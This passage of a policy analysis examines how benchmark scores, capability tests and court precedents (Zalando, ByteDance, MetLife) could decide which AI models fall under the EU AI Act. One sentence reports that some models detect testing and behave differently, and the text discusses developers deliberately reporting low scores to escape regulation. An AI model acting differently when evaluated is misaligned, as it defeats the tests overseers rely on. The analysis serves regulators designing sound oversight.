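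Artificial Analysis gave more weight to hidden test sets in September 2026, explicitly to prevent gaming. Hidden tests are harder to use in a law, because developers cannot run them to check whether the law covers them. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore want public benchmarks if providers have to assess themselves, and would let the authority hold hidden versions. A developer could use the public test to decide whether to notify the regulator, which could use the hidden one if it doubted the result.

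### Which attempt counts

A developer can also choose which results to report. It might advertise its best score from many attempts but give the regulator the score from a single attempt with a bare prompt. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that most of the highest MMLU-Pro scores came from elaborate set-ups, such as showing the model 32 worked examples and taking the best of eight answers.

Even with an identical test, a developer can report a lower score by running the test several times and choosing the lowest result. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the lowest of eight runs is on average about 1.4 points below the true mean. A law can prevent this by requiring developers to report the average of a set number of runs and to record every run. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose averaging three runs for most question-and-answer tests and using a single run for MMLU-Pro.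 They also specify the prompting method, so that a developer cannot choose a worse one.

The reverse problem is poor elicitation, where the tester fails to bring out a model's full ability. In Hobbhahn and colleagues' own trial, DeepSeek's R1, one of the stronger reasoning models of early 2025, came 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before answering. The researchers acknowledge that this part of the trial was broken. The table also gives Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, 73% on the hard mathematics questions, level with OpenAI's o1-preview. This is presumably one of the missing scores that the researchers filled in statistically. They describe the trial as a proof of concept, and it would not have been adequate evidence for deciding anyone's legal status.

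Errors like these matter more if a law requires testing in stages. To save money, the same proposal would excuse a model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro from all further tests. R1's faulty score of 50% would have excused it at the first step. A developer trying to avoid the law would also have to underperform on only one test. A regulator could reduce this risk by checking a few of the excused models itself. If the regulator got much better results with the methods that a provider claimed to have used, the proposal would replace the provider's score with the regulator's.

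### Variation between runs and margins of error

Models do not always give the same answer to the same question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and 18 models were tested several times on each.

The five best models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all the variants in a group correctly every time, the average fell to 85.8%, and scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. A 90% threshold would cover all five models under the first scoring rule but not all five under the second.

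The right rule depends on what the law uses the score for. For a hospital that relies on a model's answers, consistency matters most. Someone using a model to plan an attack can ask the same question twenty times and keep the best answer, so a trigger meant to address misuse should measure a model's best result over several attempts. Some models can also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, so repeating the test will not show how they behave in ordinary use.

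The number of questions creates a separate uncertainty. A score near 50% has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way on 2,500 questions, and about three on 1,000. These margins describe how well the model would probably do on other questions of the same kind, so Gemini 3's 48.4% on the full exam would not rule out an ability to answer half of all such questions. If a law set its trigger as a score on one exact set of questions, this margin would not apply, but the score would be weaker evidence of the model's general ability.

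A law could deal with uncertainty in a model's score by stating which end of the interval counts. Suppose a model's index score is 149, with an interval from 146 to 152, and the threshold is 150. If crossing the threshold only leads to a closer look, the regulator should use the upper end and include the model. If it leads directly to restrictions, using the lower end is fairer, and the model is excluded until there is better evidence. More tests would usually narrow the interval for an index score.

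### Who should run the test, and when

Developers can test a model before release and know best how to get good results from it, but they have the strongest interest in the outcome. Outside testers can apply the same methods to competing developers' models. Artificial Analysis, for example, runs every model under the same conditions and allows reasoning models as many output tokens as the developer permits. Some of Epoch AI's data come from its own consistent tests, but Ho and colleagues note that the rest come from outside sources whose methods can differ between models.

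A regulator could afford to run ordinary benchmarks itself. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest excluding tests that cost more than $1,000 or take one skilled person more than three days. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that there will be 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. Running six benchmarks on each model within those limits would cost at most $462,000 and take at most 1,386 working days, or about a year's work for six people. That is a lot for the AI Office's evaluation unit of 36, but not impossible. The regulator would also need to do most of the setup only once per benchmark.

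The regulator would also need to check the marking. Many newer benchmarks use a language model to mark written answers. On one test of office work, Artificial Analysis draws its markers from a panel of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, to reduce bias towards any one company's products. In a legal dispute, a developer could reasonably object if its model was covered because of marks given by a competitor's model. The regulator could have people check the marking on a sample of answers, especially if a few marks would change the result.

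A final score exists only after the developer has trained the model, which is too late for any duty that should apply during training. The developer can test unfinished versions or forecast the final score from smaller models, but the forecast may be wrong, particularly if post-training adds a lot of ability. Independent testers usually have to wait longer, until the developer offers access to customers, so they cannot test a model that the developer keeps for its own use.

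A score from launch day may also understate what a model can do after the developer updates it or gives it better tools. A benchmark trigger therefore needs a rule for retesting, such as a new test after every major update and at least once a year.

### Tests of dangerous capabilities

General benchmarks mostly measure knowledge, reasoning and programming. A model with a high score is more likely to be able to help with an attack, but the score doesn't show whether it can. MegaSyn, the drug-discovery model that listed toxic molecules, would have failed Humanity's Last Exam. To cover a specialised model like this, a law would need a test of the dangerous capability itself.

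The Joint Research Centre's studies treat general capability tests and safety benchmarks separately. Hobbhahn and colleagues deal with general capability and warn that a regulator would learn little about a model's abilities in biology from programming tests. Vanschoren (2025) covers safety benchmarks in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) addresses an earlier legal step, which is deciding whether a model is general-purpose. A model that is not general-purpose cannot enter the systemic-risk category, however dangerous it is.

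Some developers already use dangerous-capability tests as triggers in their safety policies. Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5.2 could help specialists with difficult scientific projects, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. In that scenario, 13 of the 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model's assessments of its ideas' novelty were often wrong.

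Anthropic decided that these results did not cross its next biology threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed with the decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but complained that the company had not made clear what result would have crossed the threshold. He described such judgements as ultimately a matter of "vibes". A company can use judgement in its own policy, but a legal trigger based on judgement would leave other developers unsure when they were covered. But it is hard to choose one number when the time saved, the participants' opinions and the feasibility scores support different conclusions.

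A workable compromise would be to let a dangerous-capability result start a formal review. The law could, for example, require notification if specialists complete a set task much faster with the model than without it, and leave the final decision to a panel that sees all the evidence. Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection would still apply, because a developer could avoid notification by not running the test. The law would therefore have to make the test compulsory for a group of models chosen by another measure, such as compute, spending or general benchmark scores. Specialised models could be chosen by whether they were trained on certain biological or chemical data.

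The regulator would also have to test the right version of the model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic gives Fable strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity and offers Mythos only to approved organisations. A test of Fable would partly measure how well the safeguards block requests and understate what a thief could do with a stolen copy. To decide whether the model needs protection against theft, the regulator should test it with the safeguards removed.

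## Zalando, ByteDance and MetLife: how courts have judged designations of large firms

A company that disagrees with its designation can go to court, where the regulator has to defend its figures and reasons. Regulators of online platforms and financial companies have already had to do this. The EU designated Zalando and ByteDance using numerical thresholds, and both companies lost their challenges. MetLife won its challenge in the United States, where the designation relied on the regulator's judgement.

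### Zalando: users the company could not separate

The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million average monthly active recipients in the EU, about 10% of the population. An active recipient is anyone who asks the platform to host information or sees information it hosts. The Commission designated Zalando, a German online fashion shop, as one of these platforms in April 2023.

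Zalando sells its own stock and lets other companies sell on its site through a Partner Programme. Only the Partner Programme counts as an online platform, because Zalando is not hosting anyone else's information when it describes its own goods. Both sides accepted that the whole site had about 83 million monthly users, but they disagreed about how many of them had seen partners' information.

Zalando put its user count at about 30 million, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025). The company based this figure on the value of partners' sales, which is a poor guide to what people saw. A customer might look at twenty partner products and then buy a pair of Zalando's own shoes, and the sales records would show only the shoes. The law firm A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025) explains that the General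 Court required a count of everyone who saw partners' information, whether or not they bought anything.

The site's design made that count difficult. When Zalando and a partner sold the same product, both offers appeared on one page with the same text and pictures, and customers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size. Zalando could not separate visitors who had seen partners' information from those who had not, so the court held in September 2025 that the Commission could treat all 83 million as having seen it. To escape designation, Zalando would have needed reliable evidence that more than 38 million of them, or about 46%, had not.

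The Commission had to show that the platform was over the threshold, but Zalando had to prove that some of its users did not count toward it. The law firm Gouache's *Presumption of exposure to third-party content* calls this a partial reversal of the burden of proof.

The judges knew that a broad definition could lead platforms to overestimate their number of users. Garot (2026), in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*, writes that they saw no problem with this, because designation depends on passing a threshold and not on the exact number. But an underestimate would defeat the purpose of the law. This reasoning is weak for a platform just below the threshold, since an overestimate of a few million users could push it over.

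Zalando also argued that the number of users is a poor indicator of how dangerous a platform is. The court replied that a marketplace of this size can bring dangerous or illegal products to a large part of the population, so the criterion was not manifestly inappropriate. Pingen (2025), in *GC*, reports that Amazon challenged its own designation and lost in November 2025. EU Law Analysis (2026) notes that the court again linked a platform's risk to its reach in that ruling.

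Zalando has appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. Its six grounds include claims that the General Court wrongly presumed exposure and reversed the burden of proof (MLex, *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal*, 2026). The result will also matter to OpenAI, whose ChatGPT is a designated service (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

### ByteDance: disputing what the numbers prove

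The EU's Digital Markets Act regulates "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses depend on to reach customers. A company must meet three requirements to be designated a gatekeeper, and the Act presumes that it meets each one if its figures reach set thresholds. The Commission designated ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in September 2023.

| Requirement | The Act presumes it when | ByteDance's figures |
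|---|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover was at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or market value was at least €75 billion in the last year, with the same service in three member states | Turnover below the threshold, market value above it, TikTok available in every member state |
| Important gateway between businesses and users | The service has 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU | 125 million end users in 2022 and more than 10,000 business users |
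| Entrenched and durable position | It passed both user thresholds in each of the last three years | Passed in 2020, 2021 and 2022 |

ByteDance accepted that it met the thresholds but disputed what this proved. It argued that it earned little in the EU and that its market value came mainly from China. It also said that TikTok had no ecosystem of linked services, that many of its users also used other platforms, and that it was smaller than Facebook or Instagram.

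The Act lets a company present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, exceptionally, it does not meet the requirements. The Commission can reject these without further investigation if they do not "manifestly call into question" the presumptions. ByteDance argued that raising doubts should be enough to force an investigation. The General Court of the European Union set a higher standard in *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024). The company's arguments must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are in question, though they need not disprove them conclusively.

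The judges were more generous about the type of evidence, holding that the Commission may not ignore an argument just because it contains no figures, provided that it relates directly to one of the presumptions. But arguments about market definition, or about efficiencies from a company's behaviour, are irrelevant.

ByteDance also had to prove facts about its own business. It complained that the Commission had not checked whether cultural and regulatory barriers stopped its Asian businesses from helping it in Europe. The court answered that ByteDance had to show these barriers existed and had produced no evidence of them. TikTok's rapid growth in the EU suggested that no such barriers were holding it back.

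The Commission made one legal error by dismissing ByteDance's low EU turnover as irrelevant because the company had passed the alternative threshold for market value. The court held that low turnover could support a rebuttal alongside other good arguments. But ByteDance's other arguments on market impact had failed, and low turnover was not enough alone, so the error did not change the outcome. The court dismissed the case in July 2024.

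ByteDance appealed, arguing at a hearing in May 2026 that it only had to "call into question" its gatekeeper status, not prove it wrong (Crofts, 2026, *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*). In October, Advocate General Biondi, who advises the Court of Justice but does not decide the case, proposed dismissing the appeal. Biondi said a company's arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses", as quoted by the legal scholar Thibault Schrepel (2026) in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*. Biondi added that once a company meets this standard, the Commission has to investigate, although the Act says only that it "may".

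Schrepel criticises the origin of the "high degree of plausibility" standard. Schrepel searched 1,061 judgments for the phrase and found it only in the ByteDance judgment. In EU competition law, the authority has to prove an infringement, and a company can produce new evidence in court. Biondi reads the Digital Markets Act as requiring the company to prove its case and to submit all its evidence with its notification.

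### MetLife: a decision without a decisive number

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a panel of regulators that can place large financial companies other than banks under Federal Reserve supervision. FSOC can do this if "material financial distress" at a company could threaten the financial stability of the United States. The Dodd-Frank Act lists ten factors that FSOC must consider, including debt, size and links to other firms, and lets FSOC add more. It does not assign weights to these factors, just as the EU AI Act does not assign weights to the seven criteria in its Annex XIII.

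FSOC added some detail in its 2012 guidance. It would use a company's size, links to other firms and difficulty of replacement to judge how far its troubles could spread. It would use the company's debt, ability to raise cash and existing supervision to judge how vulnerable it was to distress. The guidance also defined a threat to stability as harm to the financial system "sufficiently severe to inflict significant damage on the broader economy".

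In July 2013, FSOC told the life insurer MetLife that it was considering designating the company. FSOC staff met MetLife's representatives 12 times and received more than 21,000 pages of material. In December 2014, FSOC voted 9 to 1 to designate MetLife, and MetLife sued.

The legal standard favoured FSOC. A court could set the designation aside only if it was "arbitrary and capricious", and had to uphold it if FSOC had given a rational basis, even if the judge disagreed. Judge Rosemary Collyer (2016), in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, nevertheless rescinded it, for three reasons:

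- **Vulnerability.** FSOC did not assess how likely MetLife was to get into distress, although its guidance had said that it would. An agency can change its policy if it admits the change and explains it, but FSOC insisted that nothing had changed.
- **Losses.** FSOC added up the amounts that other firms had at stake without estimating how much they would lose. It noted, for example, that holders of $30.6 billion of one type of MetLife security "could sustain losses". It also refused to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral, which would have protected some of MetLife's creditors. Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction".
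- **Cost.** FSOC refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife, which the company put at billions of dollars. The Federal Reserve had not yet written the rules that MetLife would have to follow.

MetLife did lose on the one numerical test in the case, which limits the law to companies with at least 85% of their revenue or assets in financial activities. Collyer rejected MetLife's argument that its foreign business, which made up more than 25% of revenue and 30% of assets, did not count as financial.

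The government appealed to the federal appeals court in Washington, where MetLife filed its *Brief for Appellee* (2016). The two sides ended the appeal in January 2018, before that court ruled. The decision is therefore the view of one trial judge, and other courts do not have to follow it.

### If an AI provider cannot or will not supply a figure

None of these rulings concerns the AI Act, so the lessons for AI are inferences from similar wording and similar problems.

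Suppose a developer sells 14,000 EU business customers access to five models through the same type of account and keeps no record of which customers use which model. Following Zalando, the Commission could count all 14,000 towards each model, and each would pass the 10,000-user threshold for the presumption in Annex XIII. To justify a lower count, the developer would need reliable records. An estimate based on each model's share of sales would not be enough.

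The same argument could apply to training compute. If a developer has recorded 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for a project and says that some of it was for work outside the legal count, it should expect to have to show how much. If it cannot, the Commission would have a good case for counting the full amount.

The Zalando judgment helps a regulator much less when there is no agreed total to start from. The company had supplied the figure of 83 million itself, and the parties disputed only how much of it counted. An outside estimate of training compute is a much weaker starting point because its margin of error is wide.

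The General Court considered outside estimates in two other rulings, when Meta and TikTok challenged their fees under the Digital Services Act, which depend partly on user numbers. Garot explains that the court let the Commission use estimates from other companies, but annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had set out its method in those decisions and not in a delegated act. The court temporarily kept the fees in force and gave the Commission a year to adopt a delegated act. The Commission has appealed.

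An AI developer could make the same objection if the Commission replaced the developer's compute figure with an outside estimate, since the Commission's rules for counting compute are only in guidelines. The objection might fail, because the rulings concerned fees under a different law. The Commission would still be safer if it formally adopted its estimation method before using it against anyone.

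A provider that refuses to give a figure risks a fine, which puts it in a worse position than one that does not have the figure. The AI Office should formally request the figure before relying on an estimate. A court would probably be more willing to accept the estimate if the provider had a fair chance to correct it.

### How strong a rebuttal would have to be

The AI Act's rebuttal rule, like the one in ByteDance, requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model is an exception. A court would therefore probably expect a provider to do more than question whether compute is a good measure of risk. Challenging the 10^25 threshold itself would also be difficult, because the court in Zalando accepted a criterion that was only a rough guide to danger.

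The two laws differ in ways that could help either side. The court set a high standard partly because the Digital Markets Act uses the word "manifestly", which the AI Act does not include. But a successful argument under the Digital Markets Act may lead only to an investigation, whereas under the AI Act it removes the model from the category. A court might reasonably want stronger proof under the AI Act for that reason.

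The best evidence would address the link between compute and capability, such as test results well below those of the leading models. An argument that the model is useful for medical research would probably fail, since the Digital Markets Act excludes similar arguments about efficiency. The margin above the threshold also matters, as TikTok had 2.8 times the required number of end users, which counted against ByteDance. Aramco Metabrain AI, only just above the compute threshold, would therefore have a much easier case to make than Grok-3.

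Biondi's view that all the evidence must come with the notification would cause problems if courts applied it to AI. A provider that notifies the Commission before training ends has only forecasts of the model's scores. If the finished model proved mediocre, the test results showing this would arrive too late to be considered. The Commission could avoid this problem by accepting test results after the notification.

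### What reasons a capability-based decision would need

A numerical presumption can protect a decision from mistakes in its reasoning. The Commission's error about turnover did not matter because ByteDance had still passed the thresholds and had not rebutted the presumption. FSOC had no such presumption, and Judge Collyer held that either of its departures from its guidance was enough to undo MetLife's designation. A regulator that designated an AI model below 10^25 FLOP because of its capabilities would be in a situation closer to FSOC's.

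The Commission should therefore name the models it regards as most advanced and compare them with the designated model on the same tests under the same conditions. It should give the margins of error, explain why the remaining gap is small enough to call the capabilities equivalent, and answer the provider's objections. If the Commission only listed a score of 80% and 12,000 business users, it would not be explaining how those facts met the legal test, which was also the weakness of FSOC's list of exposures.

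The EU's test is easier to satisfy than FSOC's in one respect, because the Commission can test models now to show that they have similar capabilities, while FSOC had to predict what would happen if MetLife got into financial trouble. Suspending a model for imminent catastrophic risk under the American bill H.R. 9925 would also require a prediction. A high benchmark score would not be enough, because the Secretary of Commerce would need to explain who could use the model to cause harm, how they would do it and why existing safeguards would not stop them.

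MetLife also gives regulators a reason to follow any guidance they publish, or explain any departure from it. An agency might decide it is safer to publish none, but developers would then know as little about its designations as they reportedly do about the White House's reviews.

### Where the comparison is weak

Capability is harder to observe than the facts in these cases. MetLife's assets and debts were in its accounts, and Zalando could count its visitors even if it could not sort them. The Commission and a provider could test the same model honestly and get different results. The three rulings do not settle whether judges would leave the choice of tests to the AI Office's experts or require stronger evidence because the results are so easy to dispute.

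EU and American courts also review agencies differently. Collyer's ruling on cost relied on a US Supreme Court decision about environmental rules, which an EU court would not have to follow. In Zalando, the cost argument was that the law was disproportionate, which fails unless the measure is manifestly inappropriate. An AI company in the EU would therefore probably do better to challenge the evidence about its model than to object to the cost of complying.

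American law has also changed since MetLife. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. If Congress passed an AI law that used a term like "catastrophic risk" without defining it closely, judges would decide for themselves what it meant, unless the law clearly left that decision to the agency.
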